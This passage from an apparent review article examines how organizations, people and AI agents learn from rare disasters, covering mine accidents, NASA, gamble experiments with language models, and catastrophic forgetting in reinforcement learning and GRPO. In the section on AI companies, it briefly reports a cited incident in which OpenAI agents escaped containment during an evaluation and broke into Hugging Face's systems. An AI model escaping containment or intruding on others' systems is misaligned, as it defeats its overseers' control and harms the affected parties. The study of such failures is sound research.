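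After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85% for two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, for one year.

Madsen could not establish why the effect faded, but he pointed to staff turnover of 37% a year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of the people who had worked at the mine during the accident would still be there five years later.

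Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argued that attention can also fade because organizations swing between safety and other goals, such as innovation. They developed the idea from the two shuttle accidents and tested it on companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to win approval for a new drug, or having to add a prominent warning to a drug's label, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016).

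After such an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution declined over time. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue that a serious error shifts attention from other work to safety, so pressure to resume that work builds as the error recedes. But patents and articles are indirect measures. A company might also apply for fewer patents because the error cost it money, or run more trials because regulators demanded them.

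The swing may depend on how quickly an organization reacts. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* simulates the same process. In the simulation, delays in responding to one error affected how well the organization learned in later cycles. This result shows what the theory implies but is not further evidence that real companies behave this way.

### Passing lessons to other organizations

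Madsen also found that a fatal accident lowered the chance of another at any US mine by about 2.5% to 3%. This small reduction adds up across the industry. Among 1,000 equally dangerous mines, a 3% reduction at every mine prevents as many accidents as making 30 mines perfectly safe, while an 85% reduction at a single mine prevents fewer than making one perfectly safe. The effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulation had tightened, and new rules can apply even to mines whose own workers have never seen a fatal accident.

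Lessons pass less easily between Olympic Games, because each host city forms a new organizing committee that disbands afterwards. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* examines whether later hosts avoid the mistakes of earlier ones by comparing final sports-related costs with the estimates made at the time of the bid, adjusted for inflation. Reliable figures exist for 23 of the 34 Games between 1960 and 2024. All 23 went over budget, by an average of 159%. The overruns ranged from 2% in Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018 to 720% in Montreal in 1976.

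The researchers tried several statistical models and found no sustained decline. The International Olympic Committee's program for sharing knowledge between hosts made no lasting difference to costs. Hosts did pass on smaller lessons, including better ways to move crowds and improve access for wheelchair users. The study concludes that organizers learn to fix particular problems but don't change the arrangement that causes them, in which every host starts over.

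Olympic budget overruns are a poor guide to rare failures because they happen at every Games. They also may not reflect a lack of knowledge, since a city that wants to win the bid has a reason to submit a low estimate, whatever earlier hosts have learned. The early trend is also uncertain because no figures exist for any Summer Games between 1976 and 1992.

Other cities appear to have learned from the overruns. Boston, Budapest, Munich and Mexico City withdrew bids, citing financial risks. Because they withdrew, they will not find out whether they could have run the Games more cheaply, as in the hot stove effect.

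### Why disasters teach and near misses often do not

These findings fit the theory better than they first appear to. Levinthal and March argued that experience contains too few failures, but organizations can still learn a great deal from a disaster when one happens. The problem is that disasters are rare and their effect soon wears off.

A disaster interrupts normal work and gives people a reason to investigate. After Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. An earlier Atlantis flight had revealed the same hazard, but NASA counted it as a success. Near misses can make an organization less careful, as they did before both shuttle accidents, because people record the good result and overlook how close it came to disaster.

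Long gaps between accidents further reduce the protection an organization gains from each one. Suppose a mine has one fatal accident every 250 years and is more careful for five years after each. It will operate without that extra care 98% of the time, so even a strong response to each accident will provide little protection overall.

The studies differ greatly in how often the failures occurred:

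| Setting | Failure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches | Failed launch | About 1 launch in 11 |
| Liver transplants | Death within a day of surgery | About 1 operation in 90 |
| Drug companies | Serious drug error | A third of companies in eight years |
| Coal mines | Fatal accident | About once in 250 years per mine |
| Olympic Games | Cost overrun | All 23 Games with reliable figures |

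Only the coal-mining study concerns failures that are both severe and so rare that most organizations never experience one. It also compares accidents of different severity, but minor accidents are more common than fatal ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of severity and rarity. Madsen and Desai report that the size of a rocket failure affected how well organizations learned from it. None of the studies made failures rarer while keeping their severity the same, but an experiment on agents could.

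### Gaps in accident records

The estimated 85% reduction may depend on a small number of events, because fatal accidents are rare. If each of the 938 fatal mining incidents had been followed by two more years of work at the average risk, there would have been only seven or eight repeat accidents, and an 85% reduction would have left about one. The real numbers were probably higher, because mines that have fatal accidents tend to be larger or more dangerous than average.

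Organizations can also disappear from the data. A mine that closes after a fatal accident, or a rocket company that goes bankrupt after a failed launch, has no later record. If the worst performers are the most likely to close, the survivors will look as if they have learned, even if nobody changed anything.

Statistics on smaller failures depend on what people report. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organizations deserved blame. Most said perhaps 2% to 5%, but added that their organizations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported as a result. A rocket explosion is hard to hide, but a minor injury enters the record only if somebody reports it. If a mine's staff reported minor accidents more honestly after a death, the recorded number could rise even as the mine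 became safer.

Case studies have a different weakness. Researchers chose Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, so they can't say how many organizations tolerated similar warnings without harm. Vaughan notes that the benefits of reform are also hard to see in hindsight. The changes NASA made after Challenger may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can know how many.

### The argument that AI companies are normalizing deviance

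In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies building advanced AI are drifting towards failure as NASA did. Their claim is about companies and the people who run them, so it is not evidence about whether AI agents normalize deviance when they learn from their own records.

Competition can encourage companies to treat safety work as a source of delay. When a company releases a model and no disaster follows, it may take this as evidence that both the model and its safety tests were sound, which makes stricter standards harder to justify for the next model. Safety researchers may also work apart from the people who decide on releases, and their warnings may carry no authority.

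Barkett and colleagues also object that AI companies largely define, conduct and enforce their own safety evaluations. They compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical, in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

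That incident shows that containment failed, but not that a run of earlier successes had made OpenAI careless, which the theory requires. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization of deviance but does not prove it. Revisions to a company's safety policy, for example, could mean that its standards are slipping or that it is learning. The researchers also accept that AI developers discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain.

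Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies that change their safety policies are learning or normalizing deviance. If they are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and the rules should loosen over time. Companies have published enough revisions for researchers to begin this comparison, but Barkett and colleagues leave it to future work.

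## Choice experiments with people and language models

Accident records rarely show why people overlook a rare danger. The people may never have encountered it, or they may have given it too little weight when they did. Psychologists can use simple gambles to tell these explanations apart, because the experimenter sets the odds and knows which losses each person has seen.

### Learning the odds from feedback

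In a decisions-from-experience task, a person chooses repeatedly between the same two options without being told the possible outcomes of either one or their odds. After each choice, the person sees the result, usually a number of points won or lost, and has to learn the odds from these results. Some versions also show what the other option would have given.

Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) found that people in these tasks tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this underweighting of rare events. People who read a description of the odds tend instead to give rare outcomes too much weight, and this difference is known as the description–experience gap. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the later research as showing that people do not learn from feedback to avoid options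 with rare losses.

Relying on small samples could produce this pattern even in people who have seen the rare event. If a loss comes in 10% of rounds, someone who judges an option by its last five results will find no loss among them 59% of the time. If it comes in 1% of rounds, that figure rises to 95%.

### The same gambles for people and models

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave four of these tasks to people and to two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant made 100 choices in a single task and saw the payoffs of both options after every round. The researchers recruited 110 people, with at least 25 in each task.

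They also ran 40 agents per task for each combination of model and context. In the "chat" context, the earlier rounds were further up in the conversation. In the "all" context, every new prompt included a list of all past choices and payoffs.

| Task | Option A | Option B | Better on average | People choosing B | Models choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A | 71% | 74–90% |
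| 2 | Always 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | B | 28% | 14–49% |
| 3 | 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 or 0, winning in the same rounds as A | B | 91% | 59–96% |
| 4 | 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 0, winning when A pays 0 | B | 65% | 50–61% |

Task 1 most closely resembles a rare-failure problem. Option B wins 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 points the other 10%, so its expected value is −0.1. People and models both chose it most of the time. In Task 2, where the rare event was a large gain, most of them avoided the better option. Tasks 3 and 4 contain no rare events. They test whether learning is easier when the better option never does worse than the other in the same round.

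A lack of evidence cannot explain the choices in Task 1. Everyone saw the payoffs of both options in every round, so the chance of getting through 100 rounds without seeing the loss was less than 1 in 30,000. Some participants could still have seen too few losses to judge the gamble, option B, correctly, since about 45% would see nine or fewer, which leaves it with a positive average. But someone who always picked the option with the better average so far would take the gamble in slightly under half of all rounds, and people and models took it much more often.

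#### A reaction that lasts one round

People and models reached similar totals in different ways. Right after a loss of 10 points, the models rarely chose the gamble. One round later, they had almost entirely gone back to it.

Horowitz and Plonsky compared these choices with a simple rule: pick whichever option scored higher in the previous round. In Task 1, the rule matched between 81% and 98% of the models' choices, but only 67% of people's. The gamble wins nine rounds in ten, so following the rule means choosing it 90% of the time. If the loss came once in 1,000 rounds, that would rise to 99.9%. These rates would be the same whether the loss was 10 points or 10,000, because the rule depends only on which option scored higher, not by how much.

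People reacted less sharply to losses. Of those who had just chosen the gamble, 67% chose it again after a loss, compared with 78% after a win. Their willingness to gamble peaked three rounds after the loss, then declined. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people searching for patterns in the results, even though there were none.

The models' behavior did not always fit one rule. In Task 2, GPT-4o mini in the chat context chose the gamble 49% of the time, and 92% of its choices fit a rule of switching options whenever the last choice did not pay a positive amount. The safe option always pays 0 and the gamble usually loses 1, so an agent following that rule mostly alternates between them and can choose the gamble about half the time without having a more balanced view of the rare gain.

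The agents in the "all" context could have averaged the full list of payoffs, but mostly did not. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that a model trained to predict the next word may favor recent text, though they did not test this explanation. Their instructions also required a one-character answer, so the models could not work out an average in writing.

Both were inexpensive models from 2024, and the rare event happened about ten times per agent. The study did not vary how rare or how severe the loss was. An accident like the storage agent's, which happened once in 400 nights, would give an agent far less to learn from.

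### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of these four tasks on current models, but Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested a related question on 20 newer models. They presented gambles either as stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, and compared each model's choices with those of an ideal player who always picks the higher expected payoff.

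The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like the ideal player, with correlations of at least 0.86, and their choices changed only moderately when they saw a list of payoffs. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5, and a list of payoffs moved their choices much further from the ideal. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference between the groups, although most of the open reasoning models also did considerably worse with lists.

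These results make it doubtful that the strongest current models would neglect a 10% loss as GPT-4o mini did. However, Ge and colleagues asked the models for a single choice based on a prepared history, rather than letting them choose repeatedly and see the outcome each time. The experiment also did not separately vary the rarity or severity of losses.

#### When early wins harden into habits

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) let models learn from their own choices. They used a two-armed bandit, a task in which a player repeatedly picks one of two options and sees only that option's payoff. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 each played a space explorer choosing between two planets, where each visit yielded either 100 gold coins or nothing. The researchers ran 200 games of 100 rounds for each model in each condition.

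When both planets paid out 25% of the time, the models had no reason to prefer either. But they nearly always visited Planet X first, and an early win there often led them to keep choosing it for the rest of the game. With the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. After a visit that yielded nothing, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

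Sticking with an early choice can be harmless. When one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, GPT-4.1 at those settings won about 73 times in 100 rounds, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet. The habit becomes risky when early results are misleading, because the model gathers almost no evidence that could correct its first impression.

This seems to contradict Horowitz and Plonsky, whose models changed course after a single bad result. Feedback may explain the difference. Their models could see after every round whether the other option would have done better, while the space explorer learned nothing about the planet it did not visit. The studies also used different models and payoffs, so the cause is uncertain.

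To describe the learning process, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the choices:

new estimate = old estimate + A × (latest payoff − old estimate)

Here A is the learning rate, or how far one result moves the estimate. With equal odds, it averaged between 0.09 and 0.22, depending on the model and settings. According to the fit, the models almost always chose whichever option they currently rated higher. An agent like this could keep preferring the same option after a rare loss, but the experiment did not test that because the worst possible result was finding nothing.

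A developer can also build the search for evidence into the agent. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) found that several agent designs explored poorly when the model had to devise its own strategy. Agents did better when language models carried out the steps of an established algorithm that keeps a written account of what is still uncertain. Extra exploration would help an agent that wrongly avoids a safe action, as in the hot stove effect, but an agent exploring to learn about a rare disaster could cause it.

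### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

People can learn about a disaster from a near miss, without suffering the disaster itself. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether they do. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

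In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose riskier options and felt safer, although its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, such as linking a good result with safety, while the estimate comes from applying rules.

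Reading about a near miss can reasonably make people less worried if it shows that a safeguard works, but a near miss can also reveal a danger. Suppose the storage agent's engineers believe that a volume used by the live database will appear on the deletion list once in 10,000 nights. One appears within the first 30 nights and escapes deletion only by chance. At least one appearance in 30 nights is about 87 times more likely if the true rate is once in 100 nights than if it is once in 10,000. Although the company has lost nothing, it has good reason to think its estimate was wrong.

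PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes an experiment in which participants read about pilots who took off into identical conditions. Participants judged pilots who had close calls about as favorably as those whose flights were uneventful, and more favorably than those who crashed.

How people interpret a near miss also matters. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate the danger and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen.

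#### When the damage is visible

Liang and colleagues found a weaker but more cautious response in a computer game. They combined seven experiments in which 841 students each made 400 choices about where to live. A house in the safe village earned about 10 points per round. A house in either of two risky villages earned about 15, but had a 0.9% chance per round of being hit by a disaster that cost hundreds of points. Disasters struck one risky village once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of its houses, while they struck the other once in 10 rounds and hit 9%.

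Players whose own house was hit became much more likely to move away. Those who saw only their neighbors' houses destroyed also moved more often, but only slightly. This differs from Dillon and Tinsley's result, perhaps because the destroyed houses on the map made the danger hard to mistake for a success. Rare, large disasters also prompted stronger reactions than frequent, small ones, even though each house faced the same risk.

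The game also varied the severity of disasters. When a disaster took away 541 points on average, all three villages were about equally good in the long run, and players chose the safe one 41% of the time. When the average loss rose to 819 points, the safe village became clearly better, but players still chose it only 52% of the time. Players kept taking the risk even though the odds and the damage were written on screen throughout. Of the 841 players, 160 never experienced a disaster.

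### Good and bad luck in agents' written lessons

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Dillon and Tinsley's experiments directly with language models. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran a similar experiment on 11 current models, testing whether a lesson written after a lucky or unlucky result changes an agent's next decision.

Each of 256 invented workplaces had two tools for the same job. A log showed that one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

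A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on models' choices. They chose it afterward 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Models were more affected when the better tool failed by bad luck, switching to the worse one 11.6% of the time with the lesson, compared with 0.4% with the irrelevant note.

One failure should hardly have affected the choice of tool. If a tool has succeeded in 153 of 180 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 85% to about 84.5%, still far above the other tool's rate. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the models that accounted for this. One of its lessons described a single failure as "expected variance", and it never switched tools after a failure. Qwen 3.8 Max switched after 39.1% of failures. In three cases that Nakayashiki examined closely, the lesson advised changing tools after an error within a run, and the model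 treated this advice as a reason to start the next session with the other tool.

These models therefore made the opposite mistake from people who feel safer after a near miss. Their mistake resembles the hot stove effect. But when the worse tool succeeded, the job just worked, and a failure would only have meant rerunning it by hand, so the success was not a near miss in the usual sense. Nakayashiki varied luck and the quality of the decision, but did not test rare or severe failures.

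Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand, the switching rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with the option to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

The same instructions could be dangerous after a rare disaster. Before its accident, the storage agent had no record of a live volume appearing on its list. A model might therefore judge the agent's decision reasonable given what it knew, conclude that one bad result was no reason to change anything, and never write the warning. Nakayashiki tested them only with failures that gave no information about a tool's reliability, so the experiment did not test whether the instructions would suppress a lesson that mattered.

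### From small gambles to long memories

Experiments with simple gambles can show that an agent uses its record badly even when the record is complete. Keeping every trajectory in a memory bank will therefore not help an agent that responds only to the latest one. The results also vary so much between models that a developer would have to test the model that reads the memory.

In a repeated task, an agent would need about 10,000 rounds to see ten losses if losses came once in 1,000 rounds, compared with 100 rounds if they came once in ten. If every prompt repeated the whole history, the total amount of text would grow about 10,000-fold. Experimenters could use much less text by showing a model a prepared history of 399 safe nights and one accident, then changing the date of the accident and the size of the loss separately.

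Such a test would still leave out the search through memory, which could keep the accident out of the model's input. Horowitz and Plonsky's models had every past round in their input, and Nakayashiki's received exactly one memory item.

Gambles also offer only a choice between taking a risk and avoiding it, whereas the storage agent can check a volume before deleting it. The agent may also know from training that deleting a live database is disastrous, while a player in a gamble starts with no knowledge of the payoffs. An agent could therefore do badly in a gamble and still take sensible precautions when managing storage.

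Because a stored warning is a description, the description–experience gap suggests that it might work better if it stated how often the failure happens and how much damage it does, instead of leaving the agent to infer this from past runs. Ge and colleagues' results for conversational models are consistent with this, since the models chose better from stated odds than from lists of payoffs. The storage agent's warning would then record one accident in 400 nights and the loss of a day of orders.

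## Experiments on agents that learn by changing their weights

The experiments in the previous section left the models' weights unchanged. When an agent learns by changing its weights, any further training can alter what it has already learned. Researchers reported about ten years ago that such agents can learn to avoid a disaster, then forget the lesson and cause the disaster again.

### How an agent forgets a disaster it avoids

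The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to earn more. One common design is the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer, and training adjusts the network's weights to fit random samples from that buffer.

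Suppose the storage agent worked this way, with a buffer that held its last 100 nights:

1. On night 30, the agent deletes the live database's volume and receives a large penalty. Training lowers the network's estimate for deleting shared volumes.
2. The agent stops deleting shared volumes, so it has no more accidents to record.
3. After night 130, the accident drops out of the buffer, which now holds only safe nights.
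4. Training continues on those safe nights. Every estimate depends on the same weights, so an update that improves the estimate for ordinary deletions can also raise the one for shared volumes. Nothing in the buffer pushes it back down.
5. One night, deleting a shared volume has the highest estimate again. The agent deletes it, and the cycle starts over.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe this cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, which first circulated in 2016. A larger penalty does not break the cycle, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the accident. Keeping every record only slows the cycle, because the accident becomes a smaller and smaller share of the training data. An agent with a separate table entry for each situation would not forget, because training on ordinary nights would not change the entry for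 shared volumes. But realistic tasks have far too many situations for a table.

In the hot stove effect, a low estimate stays low because the agent gets no new evidence to correct it. In a neural network, the estimate can change even without new evidence, so an agent may lose a correct lesson.

### Agents that kept returning to disaster

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The best strategy is to climb to a certain point and then step back. A DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but after more training it began always moving uphill, and fell. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate settled at a constant level above zero.

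Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a disaster will follow within a set number of steps. The system subtracts this estimate from the target that the DQN learns to predict:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward the agent has received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ from there. F(s′) is the fear model's estimate, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, however rare disasters have become. There are few enough dangerous situations to keep them all.

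In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also worked far better than an ordinary DQN in Cart-Pole, but only when the fear model gave enough warning. Five steps was too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning to 20 steps. They also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a disaster. Scores rose in all three, and the agent lost fewer lives in Asteroids. In Seaquest, it lost about as many as before, perhaps because the extra points made up for the lost lives.

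The method assumes that a good agent rarely comes near a disaster. If the best strategy enters dangerous situations at most a fraction ε of the time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, adding the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. The storage agent fits this assumption poorly, because it works one command away from disaster every night. The fear model also might not reliably distinguish night 30 from the other nights before the deletion happens.

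#### Turning learning off

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether continued learning was the cause. They trained an agent to play Pong and counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle went close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched for about four hours and blocked every dangerous move. A separate network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty whenever it attempted a dangerous move, so its attempts show what it would have done without the Blocker.

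After the agent had mastered the game, the researchers compared versions that were still learning with versions whose learning rate was zero, so their weights no longer changed. They also varied whether the agent chose moves at random according to its own probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of moves | Attempted catastrophes per episode, still learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode, learning rate zero |
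|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was learning. The rate of attempts fell only when learning stopped, which strongly suggests that forgetting caused most of them. During training, the probability of a catastrophic move varied repeatedly between about one in a billion and 0.3. The same agent might therefore be almost perfectly safe during one safety test and dangerous during a later one.

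Saunders and colleagues also let agents make dangerous moves and penalized the agents afterwards. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the most reward an agent could get in an episode, yet the catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero.

Setting the learning rate to zero prevents forgetting but also stops the agent from learning anything else. The Blocker avoided this trade-off because it stayed the same while the agent learned. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and cut them about 50-fold in Road Runner, where they took more varied forms. But it needed labeled examples of catastrophes. In Pong, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so a person could label 120 of them in about four hours. Labeling that many would have taken 110 days if only one observation in 100,000 had been a catastrophe, which was roughly the rate once the agent had learned to avoid them.

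#### Replaying crashes

Lipton and colleagues tried to counter forgetting by sampling catastrophic situations more often during training, but the agents did no better than an ordinary DQN.

Ferguson and Law (2018) reported a similar result in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*. Their simulated car had to reach a target without hitting a wall or another vehicle, and it still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. They suspected forgetting, so they saved the starting position of each episode that ended badly and sometimes started later episodes from those positions. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

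Average reward can hide a gain in safety. The car earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 1 point for a crash. If two crashes in every 100 episodes became successes, but four successes became episodes in which the car neither crashed nor reached the target, the average would stay the same. Whether that change is an improvement depends on how bad a crash really is, and this scoring gave a crash the same weight as a success.

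### Making important events rarer

None of these experiments varied how rare the disasters were. Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, varied the rarity of opportunities instead. An agent looked for a partner in a game of cooperation. At each step it met a potential partner with probability p, and otherwise somebody who always refused. The researchers made episodes longer as p fell, so that an agent still met an average of 100 potential partners per episode.

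The study compared two ways of learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts a network's weights after each batch of experience. An evolutionary method tries many versions of an agent and moves towards those with the best total results. The two did about equally well when every step offered a potential partner. As potential partners became rarer, PPO did significantly worse, while the evolutionary method was unaffected.

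PPO learned from batches of 4,000 steps, so at p = 0.01 only about 40 steps in each batch would have mattered. The result suggests that spreading important events among more uneventful steps can impair learning even when the number of important events per episode stays the same. If this also holds for disasters, an agent could learn less from each accident because more safe nights surround it. The evolutionary method would not necessarily prevent this. It scores each version by its total result, so it needs trials long enough to include a disaster, as did the developer in the earlier example who compared agents on 50 tasks.

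### Language models that retrain on their own successes

Language models can also improve by learning from their own answers. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, a program keeps the correct attempts, and the developer trains the model on those. The process then repeats with the new model. Like the promotion system that Levinthal and March criticized, the filter lets only successes through.

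Training a model on its own correct answers also favors easy problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, and attempts each eight times. On average, the easy problem contributes 7.2 correct answers to the training data and the hard one contributes 0.4. The hard problem has a 66% chance of contributing nothing. The next model trains mostly on easy problems, so it may have even less success with hard ones.

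Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) call this tail narrowing in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. They trained four models on the models' own correct solutions to math problems, with eight attempts per problem. Llama2-7B found a correct answer to only 52.6% of the problems, so its training data contained nothing about the rest. Two of the models averaged lower on the main tests than when trained on the dataset's solutions. Mistral-7B, for example, averaged 25.2 instead of 28.3.

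When Ding and colleagues added a correct solution for every problem a model had failed to solve, performance improved, which supports their explanation that the missing problems were limiting the models' performance. More attempts also helped but took a lot of computation. Revealing the first steps of a known solution and letting the model finish took less computation and raised Mistral-7B's average to 31.2.

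Like AWM, a filter of this kind would discard the storage agent's accident once the judge had labeled it a failure. Nights when the agent skipped the check without causing an accident would count as much as nights when it did the check.

### Training with failed attempts

Reinforcement learning can also use failed attempts, by making wrong answers less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of learning from successes and from failures by training versions of one math model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. They measured how often a single attempt was correct and how many problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second measure shows whether the model can still find solutions it rarely produces.

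| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on correct answers made the model more accurate but left it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Rewarding one correct answer makes every alternative less likely, including other correct ones. Penalizing a wrong answer spreads its probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly concluded that training needs both correct answers, which sharpen what a model already does well, and wrong ones, which encourage exploration. Its experiments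 covered reasoning in text, not agents.

#### Rare solutions can still disappear

Including failures in training does not fully solve the problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model attempts each task several times. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group.

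Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group produces an update while missing a rare correct solution. If the model is right with probability μ and finds the rare solution with probability τ, the chance is:

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

This is the chance that nobody in the group finds the rare solution, minus the chance that every answer is wrong or every answer is right by a more common route. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, it is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is greatest for medium-sized groups because small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare solution.

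Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B followed a similar pattern. Before training, the model solved 70.5% of math problems at least once in 256 attempts. After training, the figure was 75.0% with groups of two answers, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Plyusov and colleagues then reduced the weight of groups in which most answers were correct. With groups of eight, this raised the figure to 70.3% and slightly improved accuracy on a single attempt.

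#### A rare disaster in the same system

The same method treats a rare disaster differently from a rare solution. Suppose the storage agent trains in groups of eight attempts and causes a disaster once in 1,000 attempts. Only 0.8% of groups will contain a disaster. If all the other attempts succeed, the agent learns nothing about this danger from the other 99.2%.

When a disaster does appear, GRPO can also discard information about how bad it was, because it divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts earn 1 point each, the eighth is about 2.6 standard deviations below average whether it earns 0 or loses 200 points, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. A version without this division would preserve the difference. Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem in Space Invaders, where their software converted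 every reward to +1 or −1, so they could not make the penalty for a catastrophe outweigh the points from the rest of the game.

Plyusov and colleagues' correction could make this problem worse. It multiplies each group's effect by (1 − the share of correct answers)^γ, most often with γ = 0.5. A group with one success in eight keeps about 94% of its effect, but a group with one failure in eight keeps only about 35%. That makes sense for preserving rare solutions, but it would weaken the agent's response to a rare disaster.

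Zhu and colleagues point out that penalties stop once a model no longer produces the wrong answer, which they consider an advantage because the model does not overtrain on problems it has mastered. But when the mistake is a disastrous one, this recreates the conditions in which the game-playing agents forgot. The agent avoids the mistake, so the penalties end, while training on other tasks continues to change the weights. Their math experiments do not show whether a language model would then make the disastrous mistake again.

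### Lost skill and lost caution

An agent that no longer checks a volume before deleting it has lost caution, even if it still knows how to check. Studies of language models document the loss of skills, such as solving hard problems, in more detail than the loss of caution, partly because researchers can count correct answers to thousands of math problems. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared eight saved versions of each model from different points in its training. Depending on the model and the test, for between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions, at least one version answered correctly but the final model did not. Some of these may be questions that a model gets right only part of the time.

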